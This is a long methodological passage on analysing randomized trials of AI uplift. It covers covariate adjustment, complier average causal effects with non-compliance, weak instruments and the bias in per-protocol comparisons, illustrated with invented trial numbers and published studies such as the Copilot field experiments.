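With several covariates, the methods no longer agree exactly. Overlap and entropy weights still balance the covariate averages exactly, while inverse probability weights only come close. The differences shrink in large trials. *Shape-Preserving Covariate Adjustment via Empirical Likelihood in Randomized Experiments* (Lou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that entropy balancing and regression adjustment are equivalent in large samples. *Bridging Balancing Weights and Augmentation in Covariate-adjusted Analyses with Time-to-Event Endpoints*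 (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the equivalence to propensity weights and to outcomes such as the time someone takes to finish. Morris and colleagues found the same agreement in a London trial of online testing for sexually transmitted infections, with 1,739 recorded outcomes, where the estimated effect on test uptake was 26.0 percentage points with standardisation and 26.2 with inverse probability weighting, both with a standard error of 2.1.

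### Choosing a method for a small trial

The choice of method matters in small trials. Zeng and colleagues simulated trials with ten covariates and compared each method's variance with that of the raw difference. With 50 people in two equal arms and the same effect for everyone, inverse probability weighting was 1.6 times as efficient as no adjustment, regression with interactions 2.1 times and overlap weighting 2.5 times. With 500 people, all three were about 3 times as efficient. Regression did better than overlap weighting when effects varied strongly between people, but in those cases its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 70% of the time.

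Regression did worst with 50 people split 70:30, where it had to fit ten slopes and an intercept to about 15 controls. Its variance was roughly 28 times that of the raw difference. Overlap weighting still more than halved the variance.

For a trial near the median size of 110, this favours two or three covariates chosen in advance, with either overlap weights or post-stratification into a few groups. Entropy balancing is riskier because, as Lou and colleagues note, suitable weights may not exist when arms are small or covariates are many. For example, if everyone in one arm has less experience than the trial's average, no positive weights can raise that arm's average to match. *An evaluation of inverse probability weighting using the propensity score*, which simulated trials of 40 to 200 people, found that the usual variance formula for standard errors performed poorly in the smaller ones.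 Morris and colleagues suggest the bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis on many resampled versions of the data.

If the random assignment was designed to balance a covariate, the analysis should include that covariate whatever the trial's size. Otherwise, the standard error will be too large because it allows for an imbalance that the design ruled out.

### Choosing what to adjust for

An analyst who has seen the outcomes can try one set of covariates after another until the interval excludes zero. In the example, adjusting for expertise alone was enough to do that, and a reader can't tell whether the analyst tried other covariates first. The protocol should therefore name the covariates and the method. Zeng and colleagues favor weighting on this point because the analyst can fix the weights before anyone looks at the outcomes. That helps only if the analyst has no access to the outcomes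 until the weights are fixed. Freedman and Lin agree that any report should start with the unadjusted result, which Lin calls the "hands above the table" estimate.

A common rule is to test each covariate for balance and adjust only for those that fail. With 110 novices in the AI arm, expertise fails a standard test at the 5% level, and the analyst corrects an error of 3 points. With 109, it would have passed, and the analyst would have left an error of 2.7 points in the estimate. The rule considers only the size of the imbalance, but the error is the imbalance multiplied by how strongly the covariate predicts the outcome. The rule can also select covariates unrelated to the outcome, and Miratrix and colleagues show that adjusting for such a covariate does more harm the more unbalanced the arms are. *Adjustment for Baseline Covariates to Increase Efficiency in RCTs with Binary Endpoint* adds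 that choosing covariates because of large observed differences between arms raises the rate of false positives.

Balance tests are more useful for checking whether random assignment was carried out correctly. One failed test among many may be a false alarm, but 130 novices in one arm and 70 in the other would be six standard deviations from an even split. That almost never happens by chance, so the analyst should check the assignment records before adjusting anything.

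Adjusting for something measured after assignment can do more harm than leaving out a good covariate. In the original trial, the success rate was 60% with AI and 50% without. Suppose that halfway through, 140 people in the AI arm and 100 controls had a working draft, and that in both arms 75% of people with a draft went on to solve the task, compared with 25% of those without one. Comparing people with the same draft status would give an effect of zero, even though AI raised the success rate by 10 points. AI worked by helping people produce drafts, and the adjustment removes the effect of that help. Adjusting for time spent, confidence or number of prompts carries the same risk.

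### Skill with AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* names AI literacy and domain expertise as the characteristics most likely to change how much AI helps someone. It recommends measuring both, along with performance on a task, before randomisation. AI skill may predict success in the AI arm but not in the control arm, so a regression that includes AI skill should also include its interaction with trial arm.

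If researchers forget to measure AI skill at the start and ask about it in the exit survey instead, people's results can influence their answers and bias the adjusted estimate. Suppose each arm has 200 people, half of them skilled with AI at the start. Skilled people solve the task 80% of the time with AI, unskilled people 40%, and both groups 50% without it, so the average effect is again 10 points. In the AI arm, 20 of the 100 skilled people fail and then report in the survey that they are not very good with AI. Everyone else answers accurately. The "skilled" group in the AI arm now has 80 people, all of whom succeeded, and the "unskilled" group has 120, of whom 40 succeeded. Post-stratifying on these answers gives an average effect of 13.3 points. The apparent effect rises from 30 points to 50 for skilled people and falls from −10 to −17 for unskilled people.

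Even honest answers would have this problem, because weeks with the system can teach people to use it and only one arm gets the practice. Records from before the lottery, such as dated logs of earlier AI use, are a safer substitute if participants agree to share them. Without such records, it is better to leave AI skill out of the adjustment, because after a fair lottery, omitting a covariate reduces precision but doesn't bias the estimate.

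## Estimating the effect of use when assignment was not followed

Adjusting for covariates makes the 10-point estimate for the 400 programmers more precise, but it is still an estimate of the effect of *offering* AI. Suppose, as in the audit, that 160 of the 200 people in the AI arm and 40 of the 200 controls used AI. Estimating the effect of *using* AI requires a different estimand, usually the complier average causal effect (CACE), which is the average effect of using AI among compliers.

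### Four types of participant

Each programmer has a potential behaviour in each arm, just as they have a potential outcome in each arm. Compliers would use AI only in the AI arm, always-users in both arms, and never-users in neither. Defiers would use AI only in the control arm. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin built the modern account of non-compliance on types like these in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (1993; published in a statistics journal in 1996).

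If there are no defiers, an analyst can estimate how common the other types are, because random assignment gives both arms the same mix, apart from chance differences. The 40 controls who used AI must be always-users, so always-users make up about 20% of all participants. The 40 people in the AI arm who didn't use it must be never-users, who make up about another 20%. The remaining 60% or so are compliers.

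Suppose that in the AI arm, 96 of the 160 users and 24 of the 40 non-users solved the task. In the control arm, as before, 28 of the 40 users and 72 of the 160 non-users solved it. If assignment affects results only through use (the exclusion restriction), these counts imply the following table.

| Type | People per arm | Solved, AI arm | Solved, control arm | Effect of assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
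| Compliers | 120 | 68 | 48 | 16.7 points |
| Always-users | 40 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Never-users | 40 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Everyone | 200 | 120 | 100 | 10 points |

Always-users use AI in both arms and never-users use it in neither, so each group does equally well in both arms. The 20 extra solutions in the AI arm therefore all come from compliers. They amount to 10 percentage points when averaged over all 200 people, but 16.7 points when averaged over the 120 compliers. Statisticians say that non-compliance dilutes the intention-to-treat effect.

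The compliers' rows are calculated by subtraction. The 160 controls without AI are a mixture of never-users and compliers. Never-users account for 24 of their 72 solutions, so compliers account for the other 48. In the AI arm, always-users account for 28 of the users' 96 solutions, which leaves 68 for compliers. The subtraction is also a weak test of the assumptions. If only 10 of the 160 controls without AI had solved the task, the compliers' count would have been −14, and either an assumption or the usage data would have been wrong. These counts pass the test, but an assumption could still be false.

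### Dividing by the compliance gap

In symbols, let π with a subscript be the share of compliers (c), always-users (a) or never-users (n), and let τ with subscript c be the CACE. The intention-to-treat effect is the average of the three types' effects:

$$\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0 = \pi_c\,\tau_c + \pi_a \cdot 0 + \pi_n \cdot 0$$

The share using AI is π_c + π_a in the AI arm and π_a in the control arm, so the compliance gap equals π_c. Dividing one difference by the other leaves the compliers' effect, where D stands for the share using AI:

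$$\tau_c = \frac{\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0}{\bar D_1 - \bar D_0} = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{0.80 - 0.20} = 0.167$$

Bloom (1984), in *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs*, dealt with the simpler case in which some people assigned to a programme don't turn up. If the controls can't join the programme, there are no always-users, and the divisor is the share of the treatment arm that took part. If no control had used AI in the invented trial, the estimate would have been 10/0.8, or 12.5 points. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved the result for the general case, without assuming that the treatment affects everyone equally. Economists mostly call the CACE the local average treatment effect (LATE), which is Imbens and Angrist's name for it.

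Economists also call the lottery an instrument, meaning something that changes whether people use AI and has no other route to the outcome. The standard way to analyse one is two-stage least squares. The first stage is a regression of use on assignment, which here predicts a use rate of 0.8 for everyone in the AI arm and 0.2 for every control. The second is a regression of success on predicted use. Success rises by 0.10 while predicted use rises by 0.6, so the slope is again 0.167. The regression form is handy because it accepts covariates and gives a standard error. (An analyst who runs the two stages by hand will get a wrong standard error from the second, so it is better to let the software do both.)

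The method keeps everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), two instructors in the treatment group never carried out their plans for using AI in class. The ordinary regression leaves out their classes, so it loses some of the protection of random assignment, while the instrumental-variable version includes them.

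In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), the estimated compliance gap was 70 points for less educated participants and 71 for more educated ones, so the CACE would be about 1.4 times the intention-to-treat effect. The researchers had direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of controls, and suspected another 7% because they left the page and their word count then jumped. The paper treats its intention-to-treat estimates as conservative, which is fair for a claim that AI makes people productive. In a safety evaluation, the same bias is dangerous because contamination makes a hazardous model look less helpful than it is.

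### Precision and weak instruments

Dividing by 0.6 enlarges the standard error along with the estimate, from 4.95 points to 8.25. The 95% interval for the CACE then runs from about 0.5 to 32.8 points. This treats the gap of 60 points as known, although chance affects it too. Allowing for that changes the interval only to 0.6 to 32.8. (The US Department of Labor's *The Green Jobs and Health Care Impact Evaluation* (2017) compares three ways of computing such a standard error: Bloom's division, instrumental variables, and resampling the data.)

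The estimate is 2.02 standard errors from zero both before and after the division, so the correction makes the effect bigger without strengthening the evidence for it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. The p-value in the invented trial is about 0.04 for both effects, so neither would meet that threshold.

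When the gap is small, the estimate becomes unreliable because chance can push the divisor close to zero. Econometricians call this a weak instrument. In 1995 the economists Bound, Jaeger and Baker took a study of schooling and earnings that used people's quarter of birth as its instrument, replaced the real birth quarters with random numbers, and still got estimates that looked precise. That study combined many weak instruments, which makes the problem worse than in a trial with one lottery, but an ordinary confidence interval can mislead in either case.

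The Anderson–Rubin interval, based on a test proposed in 1949, avoids dividing by the gap in AI use between the arms. The analyst picks a candidate effect, subtracts it from the result of everyone who used AI, and checks whether the arms still differ by more than chance would explain. For a candidate of 10 points, the AI arm's average falls by 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, to 52%, and the controls' by 2 points, to 48%. The remaining difference of 4 points is less than one standard error, so 10 stays in the interval. For a candidate of 40 points, the adjusted averages are 28% and 42%, which are 2.8 standard errors apart, so 40 is excluded. The resulting interval runs from 0.5 to 33.0 points. It is nearly the same as the ordinary interval because the gap of 60 points is 15 times its own standard error of 4, and the usual rule-of-thumb minimum is a little over 3.

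Now suppose that 50% of the AI arm and 40% of the controls had used AI, with success rates of 53% and 50%. The gap in use is only about twice its standard error. The estimated CACE is 3/0.1 = 30 points, and the ordinary interval runs from about −72 to 132. If use and success are unrelated within each arm, the Anderson–Rubin interval includes every effect from −100 to 100 points, even the very harmful ones that the ordinary interval seems to exclude. We can learn nothing about the effect of use from such a trial, although its intention-to-treat estimate is no less reliable.

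### Expectancy effects and the exclusion restriction

A drug trial can give its controls a placebo, but people in an uplift trial know whether they have the AI, and knowing may change how hard they work. Controls who signed up hoping to try a new model may make less effort when they don't get it. People in the AI arm may try harder because the tool is new, or because they can guess what the researchers hope to find. Either would raise the AI arm's relative success even if nobody used the AI. The opposite can happen too, if controls set out to prove they can do without the AI or if people in the AI arm make less effort because they have it.

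Imbens and Angrist point out that random assignment doesn't guarantee the exclusion restriction, and that researchers have to argue for it case by case. If participants' disappointment or enthusiasm about their assignment affects the outcome, the intention-to-treat effect still describes what assignment did in this trial, but part of it comes from reactions that an employer or an attacker might never experience.

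If assignment itself raises the AI arm's success rate relative to the control arm's by an average of δ points, regardless of whether people use AI, the CACE becomes (10 − δ)/0.6. For example, δ could be 2 points if discouragement lowered the success rate of the 160 controls without AI by 2.5 points.

| Direct effect of assignment (δ) | CACE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 20.0 | 3.8 to 36.2 |
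| 0 | 16.7 | 0.5 to 32.8 |
| 2 points | 13.3 | −2.8 to 29.5 |
| 5 points | 8.3 | −7.8 to 24.5 |
| 10 points | 0 | −16.2 to 16.2 |

Each point of direct effect moves the estimate by 1.67 points, or by 5 points if the gap is 20 points. In the invented trial, a direct effect of 0.3 points is enough to bring zero into the interval. Analysts can rarely measure the direct effect, δ, but they can report how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Readers can then decide whether disappointment could plausibly have an effect that large.

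Researchers can sometimes partly check whether access has an effect of its own by looking at people who had access but never used the tool. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a four-week trial at the e-commerce company Alibaba, which randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 new customer service agents an assistant that suggested replies. Of the agents with access, 17.9% never used a suggestion, and the paper found no statistically significant effect of access on their main outcomes. This is useful evidence, but a test on a fraction of one arm can miss a modest effect. It also leaves open whether access changed the effort of the agents who did use suggestions, because their outcomes combine the effects of access and use.

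Contact between participants breaks the exclusion restriction in another way. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiated in groups of three, and every member of a group had access to the same kind of AI help. Between 28% and 38% of those assigned AI never used it for a proposal, and the paper divides the individual intention-to-treat effect by the share who used it. But a never-user still bargained with two people who may have been using AI. Assignment can change the never-user's result through the others' use, so the derivation's assumption of zero effect on never-users is doubtful.

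### One prompt or constant reliance

So far we have treated each programmer as either using AI or not. In real logs, use ranges from a single abandoned prompt to a whole day of copying and pasting, so the correction depends on how the analyst defines "use". Suppose it means sending at least one prompt, and 180 people in the AI arm and 50 controls did that. The gap in use between the arms is then 65 percentage points, and the CACE is 10/0.65 = 15.4. If "use" means relying on AI for most of the task, and 90 people in the AI arm and 10 controls did that, the gap is 40 points and the CACE is 10/0.40 = 25.

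The second figure is less trustworthy because it attributes the entire 10 points to heavy users, which assumes that light use had no effect. *Accounting for Dropouts in Evaluations of Social Programs* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1998) examines the same problem and finds that the assumption behind the standard correction is typically violated when dropouts received part of the treatment before leaving. In the original trial, if the 40 "non-users" in the AI arm had tried a few prompts and gained 5 points from them, they would have contributed 0.2 × 5 = 1 point to the intention-to-treat effect, and the compliers' effect would be 9/0.6 = 15 points instead of 16.7. A low threshold is safer because the people below it have had no help, but the result then averages over light and heavy use.

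The alternative is to treat use as a quantity. The Alibaba trial measured the share of each agent's daily chats in which the agent sent a suggestion, edited or not. Agents with access averaged 29%, and 6.2% of them used a suggestion in every chat. The estimated effect of use is then the effect of going from using suggestions in no chats to using them in all chats, which is roughly 3.5 times the effect of access. Most agents used suggestions in far fewer than all their chats, so this figure is an extrapolation based on the assumption that each extra chat with AI helps as much as the first. *Two Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* shows that when treatment varies in intensity like this, two-stage least squares estimates a weighted average of the effects of successive increases in use, with more weight on the increases that assignment caused in more people.

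### Defiers

The derivation also assumed that there are no defiers, which Imbens and Angrist call monotonicity. They consider it plausible in trials where participants themselves decide whether to comply. It holds automatically when controls can't get the treatment.

Exceptions are easy to imagine in AI trials. Someone assigned to a clumsy research interface that records every prompt might give up on AI, but in the control arm the same person would have quietly used their favourite chatbot. This person is a defier if the study counts use of any AI, as the question about uplift requires, but appears to be a never-user if it counts only use of its own system.

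Suppose 70% of the programmers are compliers and 10% each are defiers, always-users and never-users. Use is then 80% in the AI arm and 20% in the control arm, as before. Suppose also that AI raises compliers' success by 20 points and defiers' by 40. Because defiers use AI only when assigned to the control arm, their gain is subtracted, and the intention-to-treat effect is 0.7 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 = 10 points. The ratio is again 16.7, which is less than the effect on either group whose use depended on the lottery. Imbens and Angrist show that with enough defiers, the difference between the arms can be zero or negative even if AI helps every person. The error is small when there are few defiers, and disappears if AI has the same effect on compliers and defiers.

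In their example of a doubtful case, two officials screen applicants for a social programme. The official who is stricter overall may still admit some people the other would reject. A trial that compares two AI systems is similar, because some participants would use only the first system and others only the second, even if one is more popular.

### Whom the estimate describes

Compliers are an odd group to care about because nobody can identify them individually and the trial's own rules help determine who they are. A stricter ban, for example, turns some always-users into compliers. The economist Angus Deaton has written that he finds it hard to make sense of an average effect for such a group. The usual defence is that a trial with non-compliance contains direct evidence only about compliers' effects, and that a clear answer about 60% of the participants is better than none. For AI trials,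 I think the answer's usefulness depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

A company that plans to make everyone use AI also needs to know the effect on never-users, but none of them used AI in the trial. A safety evaluator may worry most about determined attackers, who would ignore a ban. In a trial such people are always-users, so their results without AI are unknown. An analyst can still bound the average effect for all 400 programmers by filling in the unknown results with the worst and best cases. Always-users solve the task 70% of the time with AI, so their effect lies between −30 and 70 points. Never-users solve it 60% of the time without AI, so theirs lies between −60 and 40. Weighting the three types by their shares gives an average effect between −8 and 32 points, before allowing for chance.

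An analyst can describe the compliers as a group, even though nobody can identify them individually. Suppose each arm has 100 novices and 100 experts. Among novices, 90% used AI in the AI arm and 10% did in the control arm. Among experts, 70% and 30% did. The difference is 80 percentage points for novices and 40 for experts, so 80 of the 120 compliers in each arm are novices. Novices therefore make up two thirds of the compliers but only half of the trial.

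This matters when an analyst combines groups. With the earlier success rates, the intention-to-treat effect is 20 points for novices and 0 for experts, so the CACE is 20/0.8 = 25 points for novices and still 0 for experts. The average of these two CACEs is 16.7 points if each group is weighted by its share of the compliers, and 12.5 if it is weighted by its share of the trial. The second figure estimates the effect on everyone only if always-users and never-users respond to AI like compliers of the same expertise. For trials that run a separate lottery within each group, *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) compares several approaches and recommends the one that estimates the average effect for all compliers.

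### Three field experiments with a coding assistant

The best-known use of this method on AI is in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed three experiments with GitHub Copilot as it was in 2022 and 2023, when it mainly completed code as a developer typed. The results are weak evidence of how current coding agents affect productivity, but they show how the method performs when many people ignore a tool and the control group later gets it.

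Microsoft began its experiment in September 2022, assigning some developers individually and others by team. It emailed the treatment group an invitation to sign up. Accenture, a consulting firm, assigned developers individually from July 2023, offered training and asked managers to encourage use. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited all its developers over about six weeks in autumn 2023, team by team in random order. After exclusions, the three experiments had 1,521, 316 and 3,030 developers, or 4,867 in total. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) each developer completed per week.

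At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the treatment group signed up for Copilot in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%. In April the company ended the experiment early because controls were asking for access. By January 2024, 75.6% of the treatment group and 64.0% of the controls had adopted Copilot, so the gap had shrunk to about 12 points. At Accenture, adoption in the treatment group levelled off at just over 60%. In April 2024, four months after the controls got access, adoption was 69.4% in the treatment group and 24.4% among the controls.

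Cui and colleagues used assignment as the instrument for adoption, in a regression that also allowed for fixed differences between developers and between weeks. The changing adoption gap is a problem for that regression because the effect is harder to detect when the gap is small. If adopting Copilot raises output by 25%, the arms differ by 10% in a week when the gap is 40 percentage points but by only 2.5% when it is 10 points, with the same random variation in output. Cui and colleagues therefore weighted each period by its adoption gap. The table gives the estimated percentage change in weekly pull requests, with standard errors in brackets.

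| Estimate | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of assignment, before controls had access | 3.9 (3.8) | 9.4 (9.7) | not reported | 4.7 (3.6) |
| Effect of adoption, same weeks | 22.2 (22.0) | 18.7 (19.0) | not reported | 20.2 (14.4) |
| Effect of adoption, all weeks, unweighted | 10.5 (24.8) | 16.0 (21.3) | 54.0 (42.6) | 18.7 (15.1) |
| Effect of adoption, all weeks, weighted | 27.4 (12.9) | 17.9 (18.7) | 54.0 (42.6) | 26.1 (10.3) |

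The main result is the last figure, a 26.08% increase with a standard error of 10.3%, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The combined estimate weights each company's estimate by its precision, so Microsoft's gets about 64% of the weight and the manufacturer's gets about 6%, even though the manufacturer had the most developers. Microsoft is also the only company whose own estimate is statistically significant.

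The first two rows show this division. At Microsoft, 3.9 divided by 22.2 implies an average gap of about 18 percentage points over those weeks, so the correction multiplied a small and uncertain effect by nearly six. Only the weighted version of the combined estimate is statistically significant. Weighting by the gap has precedents and a good rationale, but at Microsoft it gives more weight to the weeks around March 2023, which changes the estimand if the effect varied over time. The weighting was also chosen after the fact. Peng (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, registered the experiments only in October 2024, when they were over.

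The assumptions are open to question. Microsoft's email described Copilot as a productivity tool, and a manager at Accenture who urges a team to adopt it may get more pull requests even from developers who never use it. Developers counted as adopters if they had used Copilot once, even if they then stopped. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the Microsoft experiment, and a developer in the control group who used it would count as working without AI. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the compliers may differ from other developers. Junior developers who still read all their email might respond to an invitation and also gain the most, which would put the estimate above the average effect for all developers. If the less active developers responded instead, the estimate would be too low.

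Accenture also started an earlier experiment in April 2023, but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. In their online appendix, Cui and colleagues analyse the 204 developers who remained. The usage records are missing, so they assume that no developer in the control group adopted Copilot before October. The estimated effect on pull requests is −39%, with a standard error of 37%. Including this experiment lowers the combined estimate from 26.1% to 21.3%, with a standard error of 9.9%.

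## Comparisons that exclude rule-breakers or rank people by use

Dividing by the compliance gap keeps all 400 programmers in the arms the lottery assigned them to. Many researchers find it more natural to use a per-protocol comparison, which drops everyone who broke the rules. Here, that means comparing AI-arm members who used AI with controls who didn't. An as-treated comparison instead compares everyone who used AI with everyone who didn't, regardless of arm. Both methods lose the protection of random assignment, and the resulting error can be larger than the dilution they are meant to remove.

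Its size depends on who breaks the rules. Suppose the arms' totals and the rates of AI use stay the same, but always-users are now strong programmers and never-users are weak ones.

| Type | People per arm | Solved, AI arm | Solved, control arm | Where a per-protocol comparison keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 120 | 76 | 56 | Both arms |
| Always-users | 40 | 32 | 32 | AI arm only |
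| Never-users | 40 | 12 | 12 | Control arm only |

The intention-to-treat effect is still 10 points, and the CACE is still 16.7 points. In the per-protocol comparison, 108 of the 160 remaining people in the AI arm solved the task (67.5%), compared with 68 of the 160 remaining controls (42.5%), a difference of 25 points. In the as-treated comparison, 140 of 200 users solved it (70%), compared with 80 of 200 non-users (40%), a difference of 30 points.

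The per-protocol exclusions look even-handed, because each arm loses 40 people. But the control arm loses its strong always-users while the AI arm keeps them, since using AI there broke no rule. The AI arm loses its weak never-users while the control arm keeps them. If Ȳ(1) is a type's success rate with AI and Ȳ(0) its rate without, the per-protocol comparison misses the compliers' effect by

$$\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_a+\pi_c}\bigl(\bar Y_a(1)-\bar Y_c(1)\bigr)+\frac{\pi_n}{\pi_n+\pi_c}\bigl(\bar Y_c(0)-\bar Y_n(0)\bigr)$$

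which here is 0.25 × (80 − 63.3) + 0.25 × (46.7 − 30) = 8.3 points.

The incorrect per-protocol estimate also looks more convincing than the correct intention-to-treat estimate, because it is 4.6 standard errors from zero rather than 2.0.

### Which way the error goes

The next table keeps the same intention-to-treat effect and CACE but changes how well each type does. The middle column uses the counts from the example that introduced the CACE, where 68 compliers solved the task in the AI arm and 48 in the control arm, along with 28 always-users and 24 never-users in each arm. The last column takes the counts in the table above and swaps the success rates of always-users and never-users, as might happen if struggling programmers break the ban and the best ones in the AI arm don't use the tool.

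| Comparison | Strong always-users, weak never-users | Earlier counts | Weak always-users, strong never-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CACE | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Per-protocol | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| As-treated | 30 | 14 | −10 |
| Remove only controls who used AI | 17.5 | 15 | 5 |

In the last column, AI helps compliers by 16.7 points, but the per-protocol comparison shows no effect and the as-treated comparison shows harm. An analyst therefore can't treat the per-protocol figure as an upper limit or assume that the true effect lies between it and the intention-to-treat effect.

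Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young (2025), in *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance*, simulated trials of 350 people in which treatment lowered blood pressure by 5 units on average. The per-protocol analysis overestimated the reduction (5.56) when healthier people always took the treatment and sicker people never did, and underestimated it (4.45) when the reverse was true. The compliers' true effect was 5.00 in both cases, and none of the per-protocol 95% intervals contained it. The instrumental-variable estimates were close to 5 in both.

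The per-protocol comparison did recover the compliers' effect in two other simulated scenarios, where the only systematic rule-breakers were people who always took the treatment. This result may not carry over to AI trials. The simulation drew each person's treated and untreated results independently, so being healthy without treatment did not predict being healthy with it, but programmers who do well without AI will usually do well with it too.

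Even when a treatment does nothing, people who follow the rules can do better than those who don't. In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs, people who reliably took their placebo survived longer than those who didn't. Similarly, if an AI system had no effect and 66 of the 120 compliers solved the task in each arm, the always-users and never-users in the first column would still produce a per-protocol difference of 12.5 points and an as-treated difference of 20 points.

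*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) describes the general mistake as selecting people by something that assignment could have affected, or adjusting for it. They found this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. To show how it can bias results, they asked about 1,200 people whether they would keep a state judge in office, and told a random group of them that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court pick. This lowered support by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among respondents who afterwards rated the judge's politics as close to their own, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points.

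Hearing about Trump made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to the judge were more conservative in the treated group than in the control group. This difference could produce the reversal even if nobody changed their mind in that direction. Exclusions based on something measured before random assignment, such as an attention check, don't cause this problem.

### Prompt counts and chat logs

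Chat logs allow a finer version of the as-treated comparison, in which analysts rank participants in the AI arm by prompts or tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) and check whether heavier users did better. The result provides little evidence about what more use would do, because people decide how much to prompt partly according to how the task is going.

Suppose 80 of the 160 users in the AI arm are able programmers who send 5 prompts each, and 64 of them solve the task (80%). The other 80 struggle and send 20 prompts each, and 44 solve it (55%). If only 32 of the strugglers would have solved it had they stopped at 5 prompts, the extra prompts raised their success rate by 15 points, even though the users who sent more prompts succeeded less often. Solving the task also ends the conversation, which lowers the prompt counts of people who succeed quickly. The bias can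 run the other way when able people know better what to ask and keep going because the answers are useful. People who send more prompts then succeed more often, even if the extra prompts add nothing.

Coverage of a trial by Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, shows how easily such patterns are turned into advice. Participants learned an unfamiliar programming library and then took a quiz. Those with the AI assistant sent between 1 and 15 queries. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, four people who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code averaged 24% on the quiz, while those who generated code and then asked follow-up questions averaged 86%. The Decoder presented the link as causal in its headline, *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. Asking why may well help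 people learn, but participants chose how to use the AI, and someone who already understands the code can more easily ask a good follow-up question.

Estimated effects can also rise as the definition of use gets stricter. *Per-protocol analysis of the ZINC trial for HIV disease among alcohol users* estimated that zinc pills improved a health index by 4.1, 8.0 and 12.3 points when "high adherence" meant taking at least 70%, 80% and 90% of them. The analysis used weights to adjust for measured differences between participants, but its authors still call only for further study. The trend could reflect a real effect of taking more pills, or unmeasured differences that grow as a higher threshold leaves a more unusual group.

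A safer estimate uses the lottery as an instrument for the amount of use, as with the share of chats in the Alibaba trial. But this method is less reliable when the amount of use varies than when use is all-or-nothing. In one of the simulations by Papazoglou and colleagues, people could take part of the treatment and healthier people refused it. The true reduction was 5.00, while the instrumental-variable estimate was 5.55 and the per-protocol estimate was 4.73.

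### Weighting for the causes of non-compliance

It is reasonable to want to know the effect of following the protocol, which here is the difference in success between everyone using AI and nobody using it. Hernán and Robins (2017), in *Per-Protocol Analyses of Pragmatic Trials*, defend this effect as an estimand but warn against the naive comparison. Estimating it requires data on whatever affects both compliance and success.

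Suppose the researchers measured skill with AI before the lottery, and each arm has 100 skilled and 100 unskilled people. All the always-users are skilled and all the never-users are unskilled. The counts below add up to the totals in the first table.

| | AI arm, used AI | AI arm, ignored it | Control, used AI | Control, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80 of 100 solved | nobody | 32 of 40 solved | 38 of 60 solved |
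| Unskilled | 28 of 60 solved | 12 of 40 solved | nobody | 30 of 100 solved |

The analyst still drops the rule-breakers but gives more weight to similar people who followed the rules. The 60 unskilled people who used AI in the AI arm represent all 100 unskilled people there, so each counts 100/60 = 1.67 times. The 60 skilled controls who stayed off AI get the same weight, and everyone else who followed the rules counts once. The weighted success rates are 63.3% in the AI arm and 46.7% in the control arm, and the difference falls from 25 percentage points to 16.7.

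This equals the CACE only because AI helps both groups equally here. In general, the weighted estimate describes everyone in the trial, while the CACE describes compliers. The weighted estimate also has a smaller standard error, 5.4 points compared with 8.0 for the CACE from the same data. That precision comes from assuming that skill explains every relevant difference between those who broke the rules and those who didn't. If skilled controls opened a chatbot because they were stuck, the 60 who didn't will make unaided skilled people look too successful, and the weighted estimate will be too low.

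In a trial that lasts weeks, being stuck also changes over time. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* (Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues, 2024) describes weights that handle this. The analyst counts each person's results until they break a rule, and estimates their chance of a breach in each period from their record so far. A control with a 10% chance of a breach in week one and a 20% chance in week two who stays off AI in both gets a weight of 1/(0.9 × 0.8), or 1.39. Being stuck in week two leads to AI use but can also result from having had no AI in week one, so adjusting for it in an ordinary regression would remove part of AI's effect.

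In simulations by Xuan and colleagues, weighting beat the plain per-protocol comparison in most scenarios, even with some relevant covariates missing. The exception was an unusual case in which two sources of bias cancelled out, so correcting one made the estimate worse. The method fails if some kind of person always breaks the rules, because there are no rule-followers of that kind to weight. Weighting can also make the estimate less precise. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (Murray, Swanson and Hernán, 2019) cites a trial of Mediterranean diets in which the intention-to-treat estimate was 12.9 fewer cardiovascular events per 1,000 people, with an interval from 5.4 to 21.1. The weighted per-protocol estimate was 21.3 fewer, with a wider interval, from 3.8 to 44.8.

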